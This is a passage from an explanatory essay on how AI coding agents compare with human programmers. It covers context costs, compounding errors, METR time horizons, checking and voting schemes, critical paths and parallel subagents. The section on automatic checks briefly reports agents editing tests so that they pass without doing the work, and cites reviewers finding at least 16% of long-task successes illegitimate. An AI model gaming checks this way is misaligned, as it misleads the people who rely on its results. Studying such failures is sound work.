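Finally, an agent can give part of the job to a fresh copy of the model with an empty window. The copy might read fifty files and return one paragraph. This should help most when there are too many items for one model to track. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes this failure for questions about totals over long documents. The copy starts with only the information in its instructions, and the main agent doesn't receive anything the copy leaves out of its paragraph. If the instructions don't mention that the customer still uses an old version of the program, the copy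 may recommend a change that breaks that version.

### The cost of rereading

Providers charge for stored tokens each time a step rereads them, and the median step in Zhu and colleagues' data reread about 119,000 tokens and wrote 214. At the prices they used, stored input cost a tenth as much as new input for most models, but rereading still made up 59.5% of the total cost. New input made up 29.2% and output 11.2%.

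These shares depend heavily on the price list. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for stored input, a fortieth of the new-input price. At those prices, and ignoring any extra charge for storing text, rereading would make up about 29% of the cost of the same tokens.

The cost of rereading grows with the square of the number of steps, because each step rereads everything before it. If every step adds g tokens and there are N steps, the total is:

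tokens reread = g × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 1,750 tokens and compaction doesn't shorten the context, the model rereads 1.4 million tokens over 40 steps and 140 million over 400. At $0.20 per million tokens, rereading costs 27 cents for the shorter job and $28 for the longer one, about 100 times as much for 10 times as many steps.

A long context also slows the model down somewhat. In the logs, Claude's typical speed, including the wait for the first token, stayed between 50 and 54 tokens a second at most lengths and dropped to about 43 at 740,000 tokens. Codex's speed fell from about 43 tokens a second on short inputs to 29 near 185,000 tokens. Speeds varied widely at every length, so context length explains only part of the difference.

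### A person with paper

A person can keep about four things in mind and leaves the rest on paper or on a screen. Like an agent's notes, paper holds only what someone wrote down, and looking something up takes time. At the reading speed used earlier, 7 to 11 tokens a second, a person would take 1.8 to 2.8 hours to read 70,000 tokens. The programmer in the invented task finishes in one hour, so he or she must skip most of what the agent reads.

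A programmer who has just changed a function rarely confuses it with last week's version, which is no longer on the screen. When an agent has both versions in its context, they are equally easy to reach, and it has to pick the right one every time. The four-item store of human working memory corresponds more closely to the number of similar or changing items the model can keep apart than to the size of its context window. That number is much smaller than the number of items that fit in the window.

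### The running example at 40 and 400 steps

Each of the invented task's 40 steps adds 1,750 tokens, for a total of 70,000. That fits easily into the window of any current coding agent, so the agent doesn't compact its context and the speedup stays at 4.2.

Suppose the job is ten times as large in every respect. The programmer needs 36,000 seconds, or ten hours, and the agent needs 400 steps and 8,600 seconds. The record grows by 700,000 tokens. A window of a million tokens still holds it. In the logs, though, Codex's inputs stopped growing at roughly 230,000 tokens, and a window of that size would fill three times.

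Each compaction might take 100 seconds to write a summary of 5,000 tokens, followed by five extra steps of 12.5 seconds to reopen files. Three compactions would then add about 490 seconds:

36,000 ÷ (8,600 + 490) = 4.0

The time spent on compaction barely affects the speedup, but losing an important detail can reduce it more. If one summary left out why a fix had failed, and the agent spent 40 steps and 860 seconds retrying it, the speedup would fall to 3.6.

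## Allowing for errors that build up over many steps

Apart from one detail lost in a summary, the running example has assumed that the agent makes no mistakes. The simplest correction gives every step the same chance p of being right and assumes that a single wrong step ruins the job. Two steps are then both right with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success and failure are equally likely:

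n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

| Chance that a step is right | Steps at even odds | Success over 40 steps | Success over 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 67% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 96% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.6% | 96% |

When errors are rare, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do jobs ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slower than it is. A rise in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks small, but it raises the chance of completing a 400-step job from about 2% to about 67%.

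### LeCun's argument and the objections to it

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same formula to argue that models that write one token after another are doomed. If each token is wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is right only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is almost never right.

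The formula is correct if its assumptions hold, but they fit real models badly. The hypothetical agent writes 20,000 tokens, so to have even odds of success, it could make a fatal error on only about one token in 29,000. Coding agents regularly finish jobs of that size, so either they hardly ever choose a wrong token or most wrong tokens do no harm.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most do no harm. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and the words nearby, and a slip there might be an odd synonym. They therefore use two error rates, one for the k decisive tokens and a much lower one for the others:

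P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If 90 of the 1,000 tokens in a text are decisive, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others never fail, the text comes out right 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 were decisive.

By itself, this only slows the decay. If 9% of tokens are always decisive, a text twice as long has twice as many of them, and the chance of success still shrinks exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that the number of decisive tokens grows more slowly than the text and may level off, because even a book depends on a limited number of key decisions. That's plausible for an essay but less so for an agent, which has to keep making new choices as long as the job lasts. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

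They also object that errors are not independent. A model that states a wrong fact early tends to write text that agrees with it, so errors cluster. For the same average number of errors per answer, clustering leaves more answers with no errors.

Repair matters more for agents. LeCun's formula assumes every error is final, but an agent that opens the wrong file can read the result and open another. The formula should therefore use the rate of unrepaired errors, which may be far lower than the rate of all errors.

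### When the model has only to carry out a plan

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of error per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of 100 five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In every round the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so any failure was in carrying out simple instructions.

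The first test used seven open-weight models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first round, but within 15 rounds even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per round, that would have taken 69 rounds. The models were also nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping the total up to date.

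Accuracy per round fell as the task went on. Longer inputs or the model's own earlier mistakes could explain this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at round 100. With an entirely correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors, probably because models are trained to continue a text in the way it began.

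Written reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at round 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, and the software deleted it after each round, so each calculation started afresh.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models failed on lists of more than six words.

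| Model, with reasoning | Words added in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the chance of error were constant, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 additions, and Gemini's would mean about one in 540. However, writing the reasoning takes time. Using the same number of tokens to generate many short answers and taking the most common one helped Gemma3 12B only slightly.

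These models date from 2025, and an agent with tools would write a program to do the sum. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives some evidence on a later model, GPT-5.2, which had to carry out puzzle moves. When the first of eight moves was right, the others usually were too. A correct record of earlier steps thus seems to help a model much as a faulty one harms it. In real agents, the harm can be a loop. By Sinha and colleagues' rough count, 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled this pattern. For example, one agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results.

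### Time horizons and half-lives

Errors in a real job are hard to count, so METR measures how success falls as jobs get longer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is the typical time skilled people take to complete it successfully. An agent tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve falls to those success rates. A horizon describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent works on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

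METR released its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is presumably for a 50% success rate, METR's usual standard.

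The time horizon is much shorter at 80% success than at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. Both figures are rough, with ranges of 5 to 61 hours and 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5 horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon was therefore about 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5 and about 8 times for the best public models of early 2026. If the ratio is also about 8 for GPT-6 Astra, its 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week implies an 80% horizon of about 5 hours.

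The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple law for this decline. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This is p^n again, with human minutes in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive element, and the 50% horizon h is its half-life:

success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/h)

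Under this law, the 80% horizon is h × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about a third of h. The measured 80% horizons are a fifth and an eighth of h. Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and less often on long ones.

Ord has since dropped the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate change during the task:

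success on a task of length t = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

With k = 1 this is the old law, and with k below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6. That value gives a ratio of 6.6 between the two horizons, between the measured values of 5.5 and 8. For people, k was about 0.37, so on very long tasks a person would succeed more often than an agent with the same 50% horizon.

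An agent's failure rate can fall as it works even if it gets no more careful. If the tasks that don't suit it fail early, those still going after an hour will mostly be ones it can do. METR's data fit this explanation well. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An 80% success rate therefore depends partly on which tasks are in the set, and an employer who learns which ones the agent can do will see a success rate above 80% on those.

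Horizons are hardest to estimate at very high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while k = 0.6 gives 37 seconds. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord notes that their 99% horizons can differ twentyfold. The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range.

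Agents do less well on everyday work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) on research tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
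| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures also fit a falling failure rate. Tasks in the second row take about twice as long, so at a constant failure rate October's 46% success rate would have dropped to 0.46², or 21%, not 35%. The fitted k is about 0.45 in both months, although the agents improved a great deal in between.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from the same OpenAI report and a similar one from Google that forecasters greatly overestimate what agents can do. Naam puts an 80% horizon extrapolated from benchmark scores at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's real figure and 177 times Google's, implying real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Much of the gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR's figure of 1.5 hours from the spring is only about seven times OpenAI's. That is still a large difference, and the shorter horizons are probably the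 better guide for ordinary office work.

### Being right every time

A step that an agent gets right once may still go wrong the next time. Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for people. They built these from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When an answer counted only if the model was right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, these five averaged 86%.

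The best models failed at least sometimes on about 14% of the questions, while their error rate on a single try was about 3%. If those questions account for nearly all the errors, a model gets such a question wrong roughly one time in five, so a single try will usually suggest that the model can answer it.

An agent that was right 97% of the time at each step would have about an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. But misreading pictures and diagrams caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The estimate is therefore more relevant to an agent that works by looking at a screen than to one that edits text files.

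### How checking stops errors from multiplying

Suppose that a check after each step catches a fraction r of the errors, and that the agent repairs those before it goes on. The errors that remain have a rate of:

effective error rate = e × (1 − r)

If each step has a 1% chance of error (e = 1%) and checks catch 90% of errors (r = 0.9), the effective error rate is 0.1% per step. The agent then has an even chance of completing 693 steps without an uncaught error, up from 69 steps without checks. Catching 99% of errors would extend this to about 6,900 steps, though errors would still build up.

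Few jobs allow a check after every step, and a test suite may make sense only once a whole function is ready. Say the agent saves its work after every m steps, runs a check that catches every error, and starts again from the last save if the check fails. A stretch of m steps succeeds with probability p^m, so it takes 1/p^m attempts on average, and a job of n steps needs:

expected steps = n ÷ p^m

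The total length n is no longer in the exponent, so a job twice as long takes only twice as many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 400-step job would take about 22,000 steps on average with a single check at the end, about 600 with a check every 40 steps, and about 440 with a check every 10 steps.

Checking more often reduces the work lost to errors, but each check takes time, and the agent often has to wait for the result. With a five-minute test suite, a check after every step would take far more time than it saved. Good agents therefore run quick checks often, such as using a compiler to check that the program is valid, and run slow tests only at the end of a series of steps.

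The size of r depends on what does the checking. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total each time, Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking. A test that runs the program gives the agent new information, whereas a model that rereads its own work may repeat its mistake.

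### Voting on a million moves

When no outside check is available, a model can still answer the same question several times and compare the answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a very long task, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 discs. At 99.9% accuracy per move and with no checks, the chance of finishing the 20-disc puzzle without an error would be less than 1 in 10^455.

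Their system splits the puzzle into single moves:

1. A fresh run of the model sees only the instructions and the current position, and proposes the next move.
2. The software discards replies that look suspicious.
3. It collects more proposals until one of them leads every other by k votes.
4. It plays that move and passes the new position on to the next round.

The effect of the margin k is easy to work out if only one wrong move competes with the right one. Take any series of votes that ends with the right move k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The result is a series that ends with the wrong move k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of (1 − p)/p for each vote of the margin. So:

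odds of choosing the wrong move = ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k

If each vote is 99% accurate, a margin of 3 votes makes the odds of choosing a wrong move about one in a million. Over a million moves, the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is still only about 34%. A margin of 4 reduces the odds of a wrong move to one in 96 million and raises the chance of a perfect game to 99%, but adds about one vote per move.

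Voting keeps the chain of moves correct but doesn't shorten it. The votes on one move can run at the same time, but the next move has to wait for the result. If each move took 5 seconds, a million moves would take about 58 days. A short program would print the whole solution almost instantly, so the puzzle is useful only as a test of reliability.

Voting fails on any move that the model gets wrong more than half of the time. The ratio (1 − p)/p in the formula is then greater than one, so a larger margin makes the right move less likely to win. At 40% accuracy, voting picks the right move 23% of the time with a margin of 3 and 2% of the time with a margin of 10.

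Pushkin and Abbé found such moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue pieces on a single row have to swap sides. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 255 with 15 pieces a side, far fewer than the million in the Towers of Hanoi. The researchers gave the models the best strategy and let them vote with a margin of 3. The models were almost never wrong on most moves, but on a few they were usually wrong, and always in the same way. For example, o4-mini would drop one piece when writing out a long row of identical letters, an error that resembles the interference between similar items in long contexts.

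Their method, LEAD, looks further ahead when votes disagree:

1. The model proposes the next move several times. If all the proposals agree, the software plays it.
2. If they differ, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it.
3. The software throws away any sequence that contradicts a move already played.
4. The remaining sequences vote on the current move until one candidate leads by 3.

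With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when it started from that position, 74% of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

| Pieces a side | GPT-5.2, voting alone | GPT-5.2, LEAD |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 80% |

The middle column shows why estimating reliability from an average can mislead. GPT-5.2 failed every game with 15 pieces a side but won nearly every game with 16, because only the first puzzle contains a position it gets wrong. LEAD also uses far more tokens than voting alone. With 17 pieces a side, it used about 44 million tokens for 323 moves, compared with 2 million.

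Different models tended to fail on different moves, so a second model from another company might catch errors that more votes from the same model would miss. But where all the models lack the same piece of knowledge, they may give the same wrong answer, and only an outside check will help.

### Work with a reliable checker and work without one

Mathematics has an unusually good outside check. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. A single copy writing 50 tokens a second produces about 13 million tokens in three days. A run that long should produce nothing correct, according to LeCun's formula.

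Lean, a program that mechanically checks every inference in a proof, has verified the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Human experts have also read and understood it, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). With a checker like Lean, an agent can try a hundred wrong ideas and lose only time, provided that the formal statement correctly expresses the conjecture. Its success depends on whether it eventually finds a correct proof, and hardly at all on how many errors it makes first.

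Much other work has no such check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, which included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that designs a poor test gets no error message to prompt another attempt.

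Training probably widens the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where software can recognise success, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

Automatic checks can also fail because the agent gets around them, for example by editing a test so that it passes instead of doing the work. For such errors, r is close to zero, however strict the test looks. In the May 2026 METR report that Metavert cites, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

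### The running example with retries

Suppose that each of the invented agent's 40 steps is right 99.1% of the time. The chance that all of them are right is 0.991^40, or 70%. If the final tests reveal every failure and the agent then starts again, it needs 1 + 0.3 + 0.3² + … = 1/0.7 attempts on average:

860 ÷ 0.7 = 1,229 seconds, and 3,600 ÷ 1,229 = 2.9

The programmer also makes mistakes, but the 60 minutes already include the time to find and fix them.

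This calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same 70% chance of success as the last. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that many failures would happen again. If all of them did, the programmer would do best to take over after the first failure, and the average time would be 860 + 0.3 × 3,600 = 1,940 seconds.

| Case | Average time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 860 s | 4.2 |
| Check every 10 steps, then retry from there | 941 s | 3.8 |
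| Check at the end, then start again | 1,229 s | 2.9 |
| Failures always repeat, programmer takes over | 1,940 s | 1.9 |

The second row assumes that the extra checks take no time, which is realistic for a compiler but not for a full test suite.

For the job that is ten times as large, the agent's usefulness depends on where the checks are placed. Its chance of completing all 400 steps without an error is 2.7%. If it discovered failures only at the end and started again each time, it would need about 89 hours for a job that takes the programmer ten hours. With a reliable check after every 40 steps, it would need 8,600 ÷ 0.7 = 12,286 seconds, or 3.4 hours, and the speedup would again be 2.9.

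## Deciding how much parallel copies can save

All the estimates so far assume that one copy of the agent does the whole job. The strongest argument that an AI can get past the limits of a single copy is that its owner can start more copies within seconds, while a programmer who wants help has to find a colleague and explain the work.

The owner can shorten a single task by splitting it among copies, or by having several copies attempt all of it and keeping the best result. Giving each copy an unrelated task raises throughput but doesn't shorten any one task.

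Comparing several copies with one person breaks the rule of comparing equal numbers, so a speedup from copying means little unless the extra computing it took is reported too.

### Finding the critical path

The number of copies worth using depends on which parts of a task have to wait for others. A dependency graph shows this by drawing an arrow from each part to every part that needs its result. The shortest possible time then takes three steps to find:

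1. List the parts, how long each takes and which other parts it needs.
2. For each part, take the latest finishing time among the parts it needs and add its own duration.
3. Start from the part that finishes last and trace back through whichever part held up each one. This chain is the critical path, and its length is the shortest time for the whole task.

In the invented task, each of the 40 steps takes 12.5 seconds, not counting tests and builds. Suppose the work divides as follows, with all tests and builds at the end.

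| Part | Needs | Duration | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code and plan | – | 100 s | 100 s |
| Write the storage code | Plan | 125 s | 225 s |
| Write the interface | Plan | 100 s | 200 s |
| Write the documentation | Plan | 75 s | 175 s |
| Combine the three | All three | 100 s | 325 s |
| Tests and builds | Combined program | 360 s | 685 s |

The critical path consists of the plan, the storage code, the combining step and the tests. Unlimited copies would cut the time from 860 seconds to 685 and raise the speedup over the programmer from 4.2 to 5.3. Three copies are enough to reach that time. With two, one copy would have to write both the interface and the documentation, and the job would take 735 seconds.

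Splitting also creates new work. *SquidAgent* (2026) gives a formula for a group of subtasks that could run at the same time:

time in parallel = slowest subtask + re-exploration + alignment

Re-exploration is the time copies spend reading things that a single agent would already know, and alignment is the time it takes to make their results fit together. Splitting pays only if this total is less than the sum of the subtasks' times. (In practice, *SquidAgent* compares output tokens instead of seconds, because elapsed time varies with the load on the server.)

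In the invented task, splitting the work saves at most 175 seconds, or 14 steps. If each copy needs 3 steps to read the code and combining the results takes 4 more, the saving falls by half. The job then takes 773 seconds, a speedup of 4.7, and uses about a third more steps in total.

*DynAMO* (Kushwaha, Vardhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of scheduling on 141 requests about industrial equipment, such as investigating abnormal vibration in a cooling unit. A model writes a plan that lists each task and the tasks it depends on. Software rejects plans with circular dependencies, then starts each task as soon as it has the results it needs. The median time fell from 309 seconds to 190, a factor of 1.6, and the best case was 1.8. But only about 40% of the plans had any parallel branch, and plans that were a single chain gained little. A typical request therefore probably gained less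 than 1.6.

The critical-path estimate also depends on every copy getting all the computing it needs. When Kushwaha and colleagues ran 20 requests at once, an average of 19.6 failed, mainly because they overloaded the shared model servers and other services. A large provider has far more capacity, but its customers also compete for it.

### Problems that need many steps in a row

The parts of the invented task depend on one another because of how people build software, and a better plan might separate them further. Other problems may be hard to split under any plan. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. A player can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so extra players help little even if both puzzles take the same total work.

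It isn't always obvious whether a problem's steps have to run one after another. Enough processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds, even though the task looks like a chain of a million additions. The first round adds the numbers in 500,000 pairs, the second adds those sums in 250,000 pairs, and so on.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, defines which problems are parallel. The definition uses a network of simple operations arranged in layers, where each layer can run only after the previous one finishes. A problem with an input of size N is parallel if such a network can solve it with the total number of operations growing no faster than some fixed power of N, and the number of layers no faster than some fixed power of log N. Liu and colleagues call all other problems inherently serial. The class of parallel problems is called TC, and within it,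 TC⁰ contains the problems for which a fixed number of layers is enough at every input size.

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers. With limited numerical precision, a single pass through one can provably solve only problems in TC⁰. More processors can finish each layer sooner, but they don't add layers. Writing tokens overcomes this limit because each new token brings another pass that can build on all the earlier tokens. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially with the input size, a transformer can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, and so can solve any problem in the class P. A long enough chain of dependent calculations therefore has to run through many tokens, one after another.

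Rule 110, a simple system in which each row of on-or-off cells determines the next, is a good candidate for an inherently serial problem. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The only known general way to find a cell's state a million rows down is essentially to work through the rows in order. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would also give one for every other problem in P, so one is unlikely to exist. Most computer scientists believe that TC, the class of problems with fast parallel methods, is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it, and Liu and colleagues state it as an assumption.

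They go further and hypothesize that for many important tasks, including reasoning, decision-making and modelling physical systems, more parallel computation will not be enough, and progress will require more steps in sequence. They acknowledge that a parallel method might still handle most of the cases people meet in practice, because the definitions concern a problem's hardest cases. They also acknowledge that an approximate answer found by a parallel method may be good enough.

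They also prove that a diffusion model whose single pass is limited to TC⁰ stays within TC⁰ even with infinitely many rounds of revision. The speed of diffusion language models may therefore come with weaker performance on serial problems. Diffusion models that write one block after another might avoid this, since later blocks can build on finished ones.

### One long chain of reasoning or many short ones

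Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied whether many short chains of reasoning can replace a long one. In their problem, the model gets a list of the links in a network, a starting point and two possible end points, and has to identify which end point is connected to the start.

Suppose, to simplify, that the route has 20 junctions, each with two paths to the next, one twice as long as the other. The model must choose at each junction without knowing which path is shorter. If its chain of reasoning has room for the longer path every time, it will always reach the end. With a chain half as long, it must guess the shorter path 20 times in a row, which happens about once in a million tries. Each further junction doubles the number of tries needed.

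Mirtaheri and colleagues prove three versions of this result:

- If chains have a fixed length, a majority vote among them does hardly better than guessing on large networks, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size. A single chain whose length may grow in the same way solves the problem.
- If the network is just two separate paths of length L, an algorithm that looks up one point's neighbours at a time can always find the answer in L − 1 lookups. With (L − 2)/2 lookups or fewer, it is right exactly half of the time. For L = 100, 99 lookups always work and 49 are no better than tossing a coin, so there is nothing to gain from a vote.
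- If the network has junctions like those above, chains that are somewhat too short need a number of votes that grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

The first result relies on the unproved assumption that some problems solvable with very little memory (the class L) lie outside TC⁰. The other two don't need this assumption, but they describe an idealised algorithm that can learn about the network only by looking up neighbours. A transformer's written reasoning plausibly works this way on such networks, but nobody has proved it. Experiments with small models trained on the task and with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model agreed with the theory. Slightly shortening the chain sometimes meant that many more parallel chains were needed to reach the same accuracy.

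| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass through a transformer with limited precision solves only problems in TC⁰ | Proved |
| Transformers that write enough tokens can solve any problem in P | Proved |
| Some problems in P are inherently serial | Widely believed, unproved |
| Votes among chains of fixed length cannot replace one long chain on networks | Proved if TC⁰ does not contain L |
| The number of short chains needed can grow exponentially | Proved for an idealised algorithm, supported by experiments |
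| Answering mathematical questions is inherently serial | Conjecture |
| Debugging, research and office work are inherently serial | No theorem |

As with the swapped cups, an agent with tools could use a short program to trace the route through the network. The theory therefore matters most for tasks where each step needs the model's judgement or a slow tool. In Linus Torvalds's search for the graphics bug, the output of each boot helped determine the next patch. Copies of the AI could have tried several patches at once on separate machines, but they would have had to choose each patch without seeing the results of the others.

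### What splitting gains in practice

Searching for many separate facts is well suited to splitting. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to run what it calls an Agent Swarm, in which a main agent creates subagents, gives each a subtask and combines what they return. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) counts only the steps on the critical path:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (the main agent's steps + the slowest subagent's steps)

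If the main agent takes one step to start three subagents that need 12, 20 and 8 steps, the agents take 41 steps in total, but the stage counts as 21 critical steps (1 + 20). A fourth subagent would reduce the critical steps only if it took over part of the 20-step job.

Main agents tend to default to working alone during training, so Moonshot at first rewarded its main agent for starting subagents. It also rewarded the main agent for subtasks that the subagents finished, because otherwise it could have started many subagents needlessly. Both rewards shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for success on the task.

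On WideSearch, a benchmark for gathering tables of facts from the web, Moonshot reports that its agent swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. The swarm's final score was also higher, at 79.0% compared with 72.7%. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, the system can run up to 100 subagents, but Moonshot's best reported speedup was 4.5 times, even on a task that suits parallel work.

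In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured success instead of time. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each team the same limit on total steps as a single agent. On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator had an average success rate of 63%, compared with 35% for single agents. One agent in a team could study regulation and news, another company filings, and a third the effect on operations.

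On planning tasks in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On software repairs, where single agents already succeeded about half the time, teams did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent.

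Agents that worked separately and pooled their answers used 58% more tokens than a single agent. Teams with a central coordinator used 285% more, and teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents used 515% more. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may coordinate better, but a stronger single agent also leaves less room for a team to improve on it.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* timed teams of up to five agents on sets of 20 small programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, it was 0.88, so the teams were slower than one agent. The agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the code they needed existed. Their median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks.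 When 16 of the 20 tasks depended on one another, even teams with assigned tasks used 5.8 times as many tokens for a speedup of only 1.13.

Newer models show similar results on larger programming jobs. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs and libraries from scratch in Codex, either alone or with the option of running up to 20 subagents of the same model at once. The table shows average times and costs on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

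| Model and work | One agent | With subagents | Speedup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Python libraries | 26.6 min | 19.3 min | 1.4 | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, programs | 39.3 min | 40.2 min | 1.0 | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, programs | 18.0 min | 24.0 min | 0.75 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, programs | 60.8 min | 52.4 min | 1.2 | 2.6 times |

The subagents also added about 1 to 5 percentage points to the share of hidden tests passed. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a single run would not reveal a gain that small.

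The libraries and the programs differ in when their parts have to fit together. The library tests check each module separately, and after five minutes the teams passed 47% of them, compared with 17% for single agents. The program tests run the whole program, so none can pass until one agent has written the file that connects the modules. That took a median of 11.6 minutes with subagents, compared with 9.0 for an agent working alone.

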